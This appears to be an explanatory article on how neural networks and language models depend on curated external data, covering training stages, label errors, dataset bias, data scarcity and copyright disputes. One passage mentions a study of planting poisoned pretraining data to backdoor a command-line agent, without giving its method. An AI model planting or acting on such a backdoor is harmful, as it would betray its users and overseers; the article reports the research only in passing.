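# How neural networks depend on external training data, and whether they can learn without it

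## What does a neural network take from outside when it is trained?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It turns an input, such as the text of an email, into an output, such as the probability that the email is spam. A training program sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring the error in the outputs, and changing the weights slightly to reduce it. Most of what a trained network can do therefore comes from its training material. That material is an external training set if it comes from outside the learning system and people chose it, either directly or through filters they wrote. Collecting, filtering, labelling and weighting it is called curation.

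### Training as loss minimisation

Take a spam filter. Its developer has n emails, x₁ to xₙ, and each has a label yᵢ, which is 1 for spam and 0 for wanted mail. The network f gives each email a probability of being spam. A loss function L then turns the gap between output and label into one number. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the filter puts 0.9 on "spam" for an email that really is spam, the loss is about 0.1. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. Training looks for weights that make the average small:

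$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the average loss rises as that weight increases. The program moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction and repeats. Suppose a spam filter with one weight per word gives 0.5 to a spam email that contains "invoice" once, and the step size is 0.1. The gradient for the "invoice" weight is the output minus the label, 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the weight goes up by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the next email with "invoice" scores slightly higher. The gradient takes more computation in large networks, which have billions of weights and many layers, but the step is the same.

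In that formula, only the pairs of emails and labels refer to the world. If the developer draws the emails independently from some stream of mail, the average loss on them estimates the expected loss for that stream only, and the estimate becomes more precise as n grows. The training average tends to be too low, because the program fitted the weights to those emails, so developers check on held-out emails from the same stream. Suppose gift-card scams make up 0.1 per cent of the training mail and the filter gets all of them badly wrong, at a loss of 4.6 each. They add 0.0046 to the average, too little for anyone to notice. If scammers then take up gift cards until these scams make up 30 per cent of incoming mail, the same mistakes add 1.38. The held-out emails would not have revealed the problem, since they also came from the old stream. Researchers call such a difference between training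 data and the data in use distribution shift.

### A language model, stage by stage

A current language model is trained in several stages, each on different data. Developers of most models, including many whose weights anyone can download, do not disclose that data. One exception is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, for which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data for every stage and the filters that produced it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed the same order of stages on a much smaller budget to build an agent that operates a computer's command line. They did this to study data poisoning, the planting of training data to change what a model learns, but their paper also describes the stages themselves.

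| Stage | Ettinger and colleagues: Olmo 3 Think 7B | Hu and colleagues: command-line agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages | 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered web corpus |
| Instruction examples | about 2.27 million | 135,274, half of them on terminal use and coding, plus 15,096 on safety |
| Preference data | 200,000 pairs of answers | 9,369 pairs of answers |
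| Graded tasks | 104,869 | 200 |

**Pretraining** uses by far the most data. The developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Some models instead fill in tokens the developer hid, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains. In both cases the text usually comes from web crawls, books or articles.

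Millions of people wrote that text for other purposes, and the developer decides which of it to keep. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used a blocklist to remove spam and adult sites, set limits on length, symbols and repetition, and used a language detector to keep only English. This left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced them to 9.7 billion, under 4 per cent of the original number.

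The team then trained a small classifier to score each document for quality. They used collections of instructions, chats and plain-language explanations as examples of good text, and a sample of web text as the contrast, so "quality" here roughly means resemblance to a helpful answer. To set the proportions of topics, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, scored them on benchmark questions with known answers, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted score. The search strongly favoured pages on science, mathematics and software. So whoever picked the benchmark questions also indirectly picked what went into the model. The team attributes a slight drop on general-knowledge tests, compared with Olmo 2, to its emphasis on science and mathematics.

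Olmo 3 also has a short extra training stage, called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens that include many mathematics and code problems. This stage adds less than 2 per cent to the token count, but during it the 7-billion-parameter model's average on the team's mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8. The team had selected the data to raise scores of that kind, so the increase is a poor measure of general ability, though it suggests that a small amount of well-chosen data can have a large effect.

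**Instruction examples** come next. A pretrained network continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the network on prompts paired with good answers, using the same next-token loss as before. For Olmo 3 Think, the team took prompts from existing collections, including WildChat, a set of conversations between real users and a chatbot. It generated most of the answers with other developers' models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. It then ran code answers against tests that a different model had written, and dropped examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or mentions of other model developers. People still chose the data by selecting the prompts, the models to imitate and the rules for filtering.

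**Preference data** helps where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. In the standard version people rank several outputs, and the developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The language model then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Rankings can also come from upvotes on Reddit or from other AI systems, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and puts each pair straight into a loss:

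$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_c the preferred answer and y_r the rejected one. π is the probability that the current model gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The training method is the same as the spam filter's, with a ranked pair in place of an email and its label.

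Hu and colleagues took their pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preference judgements. Ettinger and colleagues used no human rankings for Olmo 3 Think. For every prompt, the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected answer from a model about fifty times smaller. On a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, training on these pairs raised a benchmark average from 70.3 to 72.9, while further training to imitate the preferred answers alone lowered it to 64.5. The useful information was in the contrast between the two answers, and to label them the team relied on already knowing which model was better.

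**Reinforcement learning on graded tasks** is the last stage. The network writes its own answers and a grader scores them. Where possible, the grader is a verifier, a program or rule that checks correctness. For Olmo 3, a mathematics verifier compares the answer with a reference answer, a code verifier runs test cases, and another verifier checks whether the response obeyed constraints in the prompt. Suppose the network makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right, with a score of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean score is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the mean, so the right attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the network learns nothing from the problem.

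The difficulty of the tasks matters, and people manage it. Before training the 7-billion-parameter model, the Olmo team removed problems that the model already solved in more than 62.5 per cent of attempts. Hu and colleagues needed only 200 command-line tasks with checkable results, and sampled 16 attempts at each task per pass. In both projects the developers chose the problems and the graders, although no one wrote the answers that the network trained on. For open-ended chat, where no program can check the result, the Olmo team had another language model score responses from 0 to 1. That model's standards came from training data that somebody else had chosen.

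### Examples, labels, tasks and feedback

Everything that came from outside in these stages was an example, a label, a task or feedback. Examples are the material the network learns from, such as emails or web pages. Labels are correct answers attached to examples. Tasks are the problems to solve, including what counts as solving them. Feedback is a judgement on something the network has already produced. A label gives the correct answer before any attempt, whereas feedback may be only the word "wrong". When there are two possible answers, "wrong" reveals the correct one, but for an essay or a program it reveals almost nothing about what a correct one would be.

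For example, the developer of a spam filter supplies emails, labels for them, and the task of separating unwanted mail from wanted mail. Once the filter is running, users supply corrections when they move a message out of the spam folder.

Without labels, a spam filter can still group similar emails, and one group may turn out to be mostly lottery scams, but nothing in the emails indicates which group people want filtered out. The developer could let the filter label new emails itself and train on the labels it is confident about, which are called pseudo-labels. But if the filter confidently mistakes bank notices for scams, it will then train on that mistake.

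If the examples are removed instead, the filter has to generate its own emails. A network with no earlier training has nothing to base them on. A language model could do it because it has already been trained on a lot of text, but the emails it generated would draw on scams in that text and could easily leave out a new one that somebody invents next month.

A set of emails does not determine what a system should learn from it. A system that picked its own objective might learn to sort the emails perfectly by length or language, but there would be no reason to expect this to help the people who receive them.

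Removing feedback does the least visible damage, because the filter works as well on its first day as it would have with feedback. But when the mail changes, the filter gets no corrections, so it keeps making the same errors.

### Self-supervised is not self-sufficient

Pretraining is the main success of learning without labels. It uses self-supervised learning, in which the network predicts a hidden word in a text and the word itself serves as the label. A developer could do the same with the unmarked emails, training a network to fill the gap in "please confirm your ___", and it would learn a good deal about how scams read without anyone marking a single message. It would still need the emails. Because self-supervision removes the need for labelling, developers can use far more external data than anyone could label. Olmo 3, for example, was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens. Human judgement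 still enters through the filter rather than through labels on individual examples, since the quality classifier learned from collections that the team had sorted into good text and ordinary text.

"Self-learning" is an even looser term. It can cover any training in which the system produces at least some of its own examples, labels, tasks or feedback, so what it needs from outside varies widely. A filter that trains on pseudo-labels makes its own labels and takes everything else from outside. In its reinforcement learning stage, Olmo 3 generates its own answers but depends on outside problems and graders. In self-play, which goes further, a system improves by competing with, or setting tasks for, itself or its copies. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) sorts this work by who takes part: one model that both sets tasks and judges its answers, agents in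 unequal roles that cooperate or compete, and larger groups in games or teams. To judge how much a system depends on outside input, it is probably more useful to ask where the tasks come from and what grades the answers.

Some systems start from seed tasks that people wrote, while others start with none. Grading mostly relies on a compiler, a symbolic checker or some other program that people built. Where no such check exists, as in creative writing, Yu and colleagues find that existing approaches largely rely on reward models trained on human preferences, so outside data still enters through the grader.

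Even a language model that invents its own tasks without seed examples draws on other people's text, through its pretraining. Yu and colleagues had several language models invent 1,000 queries each without a seed. The models produced markedly different distributions of queries, which the team attributes to what each had absorbed in pretraining. The team also compared the variety of the queries with that of a pool of 175 seed instructions, using the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. The seed pool scored 20.0, and the two most varied models scored 12.0 and 11.1 without a seed. One method that used the whole pool as a seed scored 29.1. The score measures variety, not usefulness for training, so it does not rank the methods.

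## What is wrong with curated datasets even when nobody attacks them?

A dataset can be faulty even if everyone who worked on it was careful and honest. Some labels may be wrong, some patterns may hold only in the dataset, and some kinds of cases may be missing entirely. The training program cannot detect any of this, because it only compares the network's outputs with the data it has.

### Wrong labels

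The harm wrong labels do depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose the people labelling mail for a spam filter mislabel 10 per cent of emails at random. Among any group of similar scams, nine in ten still have the label "spam", so the output that minimises the average loss is 0.9 and the filter still catches them. But suppose they mistake every message from one small charity for a scam. The output that minimises the loss on those messages is then close to 1, and the filter learns to treat the charity's mail as spam.

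Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They predicted the label of every example using a model that had not trained on that example. They used the disagreements between predicted and given labels to estimate how often people mistake each class for another, such as tigers for cheetahs, and so how many labels were wrong in total. They then flagged that number of examples, starting with those where the model most strongly preferred another label. Five online workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed only a random sample. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong.

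| Dataset | Contents | Examples studied | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 10,000 | 0.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 10.0 million | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 50,000 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | quick sketches | 50.4 million | 10.12% |

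The average error rate across all ten datasets was at least 3.3 per cent. These rates are minimums because the workers saw only the flagged examples. When experts checked a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures, they found problems with 16 per cent of the labels, which would put ImageNet's overall rate near 20 per cent. In over half of those cases, though, the given label and another one both fitted the picture, so the label was incomplete rather than false.

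Seven of the ten were test sets, which developers use to score models. The training labels usually came from the same process, so they probably contain similar errors. There is some evidence that networks learn the pattern in these errors. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models on the pictures where the workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet-large ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Larger networks may be better at learning the annotators' usual mistakes. The team could not rule out other causes, such as developers having tuned the larger networks against the faulty test labels. On the full test set, correcting the labels barely changed the ranking.

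Many of those labels came from automatic methods or crowd workers, but two corrections from 2026 suggest that experts also miss a lot. Both concern test sets, so they are evidence about curation, not about what any model learned in training.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault in it, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. OpenAI put the set together in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent), or 16 per cent of the full set. The rate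 among the other 362 is unknown but probably lower, because OpenAI picked the 138 for their difficulty.

The most common flaw, in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix without that function failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI has an interest in reporting these flaws, since its own models lose points on such problems, but anyone can check the `get_annotation` case against the public code.

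OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

FrontierMath has a similar history. It is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that over 60 mathematicians helped to create it and that experts reviewed every problem. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flags, Epoch AI released a new version in June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed,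 together 42 per cent of the original 350 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), so the errors had mostly made every model look worse than it was. The two error rates are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had added harder problems since 2024, but the jump from 5 to 42 per cent suggests that the second expert review missed many errors.

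The last stage of training a language model also uses curated data, in the form of problems with tests or reference answers. Suppose a network makes eight attempts at a programming problem and four are correct, but an over-strict test passes only one of them. The mean score is 0.125, so the passing attempt has an advantage (its score minus the mean) of +0.875. The other three correct attempts get −0.125, the same as the wrong ones, so training makes those three less likely too.

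### Misleading regularities

A network can learn the wrong rule even when every label is correct. Suppose a dataset contains 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, with 475 of the cows on grass and 25 on sand, and 475 of the camels on sand and 25 on grass. A network that labels every grass photograph "cow" and every sand photograph "camel" would get 950 of the 1,000 right, or 95 per cent, without using the animal in the picture.

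Gradient descent may well find this rule first, because the background fills most of the picture and its colour is easy to detect. After that, only the 50 exceptions produce large losses, so further training does little to make the network use the animal's shape. The rule also scores about 95 per cent on held-out photographs from the same collection. In photographs where the animals and backgrounds are unrelated, half the cows stand on sand and half the camels on grass, so the rule scores 50 per cent, no better than chance. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

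People who build large image collections usually try to make them varied, partly to avoid such accidents. One way to check their success is to train a classifier to identify which collection a picture came from. If the collections were all fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier could only guess.

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to identify which of twelve datasets an image came from. They used a linear support vector machine, an older method that is not a neural network. It was right 39 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for guessing. Given only cropped pictures of cars from five of the datasets, it was still right 61 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. One dataset had a disproportionate number of side views, and another had a lot of racing cars.

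Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with neural networks and much larger collections. They took a million pictures each from YFCC (photographs from the website Flickr), CC (captioned images from across the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from the Common Crawl archive). Their network named the right collection for 84.7 per cent of new pictures, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 per cent. As a control, Liu and He split a single collection at random into three. With few enough pictures, a network could memorise which part each one belonged to, but it could only guess on new pictures. The network that scored 84.7 per cent must therefore have learned real differences between the collections.

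Those differences are harder to identify. Liu and He thought they lay largely in the content of the pictures, because adding blur or noise lowered the score only moderately. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the signal is image size rather than content. Each collection has its own typical sizes, and resizing every picture to 224 by 224 pixels leaves faint traces of the original size. They made 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and gave them to three networks trained on the identification task. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. The effect was weaker at 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, where the networks assigned about half the textures to CC. Shrinking every picture to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it again cut accuracy from about 85 per cent to about 70.

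The datasets also differ in content. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) had a model describe each picture in one sentence, then trained a classifier to tell the datasets apart from the sentences alone. It scored 63.8 per cent, and a one-sentence caption should carry little or no trace of image size. YFCC had more outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp had more digital graphics.

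Saleknia and Sabokrou reply with a different measurement. They used a general-purpose vision network to group pictures by content, without telling it which collection each picture came from, and the groups matched the collections only 47 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because such grouping finds the biggest divisions among pictures, perhaps between animals and buildings, and two collections can contain both in different proportions. A simple classifier trained on the same network's features still picked the right collection 66.9 per cent of the time. Size and content both seem to help distinguish the collections.

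A collection that looks neutral still has marks of its origin, and a network can use them whenever they correlate with the labels. If a hospital took its pictures of healthy skin from one collection and its pictures of diseased skin from another, a network could score very well by telling the collections apart. An attacker could create such a pattern deliberately, but it also happens by accident.

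### Missing cases

The pictures in YFCC come from a larger set of about 100 million items that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, so they cannot show anything that first appeared later. Coverage within those years is also uneven. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports that a classifier tagged around 44 million items in the larger set as outdoor and only around 11 million as related to people.

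Torralba and Efros measured how much such gaps reduce performance. They trained classifiers to find pictures containing cars, one for each of six datasets, and scored them by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with cars above those without. The scores averaged 53.4 per cent on test pictures from the same dataset and 27.5 per cent on the other five. When Torralba and Efros tested car and person detectors against backgrounds and objects from all six datasets, performance fell by about 20 per cent for three of the datasets, apparently because the detectors' training data lacked some of the things they confused with cars or people.

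Such gaps are a form of distribution shift, which has an exact definition. Let p(x, y) be the probability of meeting input x together with label y. There is a distribution shift when

$$p_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq p_{\text{use}}(x, y)$$

Since p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), either factor can change, where p(x) is how common each input is and p(y | x) is how likely each label is for a given input.

The gift-card scams that grew from 0.1 to 30 per cent of incoming mail are a case of changed inputs. They were scams before and they are scams now, so the old labels remain correct and the developer can reweight them:

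$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}\big[L(f(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\, L(f(x), y)\right]$$

If nothing else about the mail has changed, each gift-card scam gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.001 = 300, and every other email gets about 0.7. But in a set of 10,000 emails, the filter has only ten such scams to learn from, and they carry 30 per cent of the total weight. If the set has none, the denominator is zero and weighting can't help.

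A change in the relation between inputs and labels is worse than a change in the inputs alone. Suppose a supplier has always emailed its invoices and then moves them to a website. An email with the usual wording, which was wanted last year, is now probably fraud. The old labels are wrong for that input, and training on more of last year's mail only makes the filter more confident in its mistake. This change is also harder to detect, because a developer can find changed inputs by comparing new, unlabelled mail with the old, but needs fresh labels to find out that the same email should now be classified differently.

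Shortcuts blur this distinction. A photograph of a cow on sand still shows a cow, so when the backgrounds change, strictly speaking only the inputs have changed. But for a network that uses only the background, the relation it relied on has changed too, because 95 per cent of photographs with grass used to show a cow and now half do.

### How far more data helps

Some of these faults come from datasets being small or narrow, and larger, more varied ones reduce them. In a larger dataset, scattered label errors average out. If half the cows in the invented set stood on sand and half the camels on grass, the background rule would score 50 per cent in training, and the network would have to learn a better one. The 2026 results on image size also suggest that the big web collections overlap in content more than an accuracy of 84.7 per cent implies.

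Liu and He measured the effect of variety in training data while holding its size constant. They trained one network on each of six image collections and another on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of pictures, then compared their losses on a self-supervised task. Averaged over test pictures from all six collections, the mixture had a loss of 1.871, and the best single collection had 1.912. Using the network trained on the matching collection for each test picture would have given an average of 1.759, so the mixture closed only about a quarter of the gap between the best single collection and matched training. On DataComp pictures, the mixture also did worse than LAION alone, at 1.822 against 1.787. LAION and DataComp both come from Common Crawl, so in that case similar data mattered more than varied data.

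Making a dataset larger does not necessarily make it more accurate or less biased. Of the ten datasets that Northcutt and colleagues examined, QuickDraw, with 50 million sketches, had the highest rate of label errors, and MNIST, one of the smallest, had the lowest. Taking ten times as many photographs at the same farms and deserts would still leave 95 per cent of the cows on grass. Generating extra pictures does not remove the bias either. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each of three collections, and a classifier could still match generated pictures to the right collection 77.6 per cent of the time, compared with 82.0 per cent for real pictures.

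Filters also limit the benefit of collecting more pages. Olmo 3's filters kept only English pages, so starting with ten times as many pages would have added almost nothing in any other language.

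## Why is good training data scarce, costly and legally contested?

Developers of language models have enlarged their datasets severalfold every year, but the supply of text written by people grows much more slowly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. Many authors and site owners also object to developers training models on their work. The web has little of the specialist material that developers now want most, so developers pay experts to write it.

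### How much text is there?

In the best-known estimate, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026 (PBS, *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*). They published a revised version with a more detailed calculation in 2024.

It starts with the part of the web that search engines index. The team put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, the plain text on an average page at 7,000 bytes, and a token at 4 bytes:

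$$\frac{250 \times 10^9 \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{14}$$

That is about 440 trillion tokens. The inputs are uncertain (the index could hold from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages), so the team simulated many combinations. The median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

The team then assumed, based on filtering experiments, that only 10 to 40 per cent of web text is worth training on once duplicates are removed. They also assumed that training on the same text several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much text. If 20 per cent is usable, 510 trillion tokens yield about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. Tripling that to account for repetition gives about 300 trillion, which matches the "effective stock" that Villalobos and colleagues reported in 2024, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

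On the demand side, the largest datasets then held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in a little under four years. The team also made a projection from computation. Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, and a common rule for using computation efficiently is 20 tokens per weight. A model that trains on D tokens then has D/20 weights, so the total computation is C = 6D²/20, which gives

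$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 400 trillion tokens. The team combined the two projections and estimated that developers would use the whole stock by a median year of 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. Developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run. With five times as many tokens per weight, the stock would run out about a year earlier.

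A newer estimate leads to much the same conclusion. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, put the stock of text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and the growth of datasets at 2.7-fold a year. On that trend, the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030. The report suggests that images, video and audio might increase the stock tenfold or more. However, Villalobos and colleagues had judged images and video too small to prevent a shortage, and there is no agreed way to convert a minute of video into tokens. Even a tenfold increase would delay the shortage by only a little over two years at that growth rate.

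Private text would also help less than its size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that using this text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But training on people's messages would seriously breach their privacy, and competing companies control the platforms. Paying people to write more is even less practical. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

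Data is also scarce in particular languages and subjects, even if the global total is large. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text, good code, mathematics and medical data among the scarce kinds. Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If its share of tokens is the same, fewer than 7 trillion of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens are in Chinese, before any filtering.

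### What repetition buys

Researchers call one full pass through a dataset an epoch. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for what further epochs are worth. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, the formula replaces the number of tokens with a smaller quantity, effective data, in which the contribution of repeated tokens decays exponentially:

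$$\hat{D} = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of epochs, and R* a constant fitted to experiments. If R* is 15 and a developer has 100 billion unique tokens, four epochs are worth about 372 billion fresh tokens. That is close to the 400 billion tokens the model processes, which is why many developers treat four epochs as safe. More epochs can't raise the total above the equivalent of 1.6 trillion fresh tokens.

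The formula implies that extra epochs never do harm, but later experiments contradict this. Kim and colleagues trained a network with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens. After enough epochs, its loss on new text began to rise because the network was learning peculiarities of the training text. They point out that Muennighoff and colleagues knew of this effect and left out most of the affected runs when fitting the formula.

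Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. For each repeated run, they found the amount of fresh text, U_eq, that would give the same loss in a single epoch. The value of a repeated token is then

$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

where D counts all the tokens in the run, including repeats. If four epochs over 1 billion tokens do as well as one epoch over 2.8 billion, each repeated token is worth (2.8 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.6 of a fresh one.

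In the main experiments, a token in a second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300. Repeating one block of text several times before moving to the next gave a higher loss than spreading the repeats out.

It is less clear how these results apply to large models. With the amount of unique text fixed, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a network with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of about 3 billion weights near the standard 20 tokens per weight, and recommends fewer epochs as tokens per weight increase. Chai and Xiong found the opposite,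 that tolerance for repetition grows with tokens per weight. Their values are probably more reliable at the sizes they tested, because they come from measured runs, while the opposing recommendation comes from extrapolating a fitted formula. However, those sizes are far below the largest models in use.

Better training methods can also get more from the same text. Kim and colleagues used about 30 times the usual weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to discourage the network from memorising. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their outputs. They estimate that, with unlimited computation, the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the combined methods. Running several networks takes a lot of computation, but one small network trained to imitate eight of them kept 83 per cent of the gain from averaging. The experiments started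 from 200 million tokens, roughly a thirty-thousandth of what Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model used in pretraining. Kim and colleagues extrapolate from these results to claim that the saving persists at larger scales.

### Permission

Much of the text in these estimates belongs to someone. A site owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore the request. About 79 per cent of large news sites now block AI companies' crawlers in some way, according to Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026), which gives no source for the figure. Blocking a crawler doesn't remove copies that a developer or a public archive has already made. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes the web as becoming a market with rules. Exame reports licensing deals worth about $400 million for News Corp and $60 million a year for Reddit.

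Books have caused the largest disputes. Books3, a collection that included pirated copies of copyrighted books, was part of the Pile, a widely used open dataset. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) says it is public knowledge that Meta trained the first three generations of its Llama models on Books3. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the Pile went offline after criticism and was replaced by the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. At 4 bytes per token, the Common Pile holds about 2 trillion tokens, a third of what Olmo 3 used in pretraining.

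In the United States, the disputes depend on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Two federal judges in California ruled on the question in June 2025, and neither gave developers a general right to train on anything they can download. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books and scanning printed books the company had bought were both fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many other circumstances.

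European courts have considered whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. It held that the company's models had memorised song lyrics, that this counted as copying, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover it. The same month, the High Court in London found that Stability AI's image generator was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. Both are first-instance decisions about different material, so they leave the general question open.

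European Union law allows commercial text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights, for instance in a form that a crawler can read. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations and to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. These requirements took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. In the official template for the summary, providers list the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, not every work, so an author may learn that a developer used a site but not whether it used a particular article.

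### From labels to expert work

Developers now buy human work that is slower and more skilled than marking an email as spam, which takes a few seconds and no training. To train a language model to do bookkeeping, they might need an accountant to write hard problems with correct answers, or a scoring guide, or rubric, that lists what a good report must contain. They might also need an interactive environment, such as a copy of accounting software with invented invoices, where the model works through many steps and a program checks whether the final accounts balance.

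In *A Stargate for Data*, the researcher willdepue estimates that AI companies spend roughly $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers, excluding their own work, and expects this to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. The essay gives no source for the first figure, and the second is a guess about a market that changes quickly. It also describes a shift in demand from unskilled labelling to specialist workflows, live environments and evaluations. Exame, citing only unnamed industry reports, reports that data already accounts for up to 30 per cent of the training cost of some advanced models. Checking the data adds to the cost, since even problems that experts have approved, like those in SWE-bench Verified, may need a second review.

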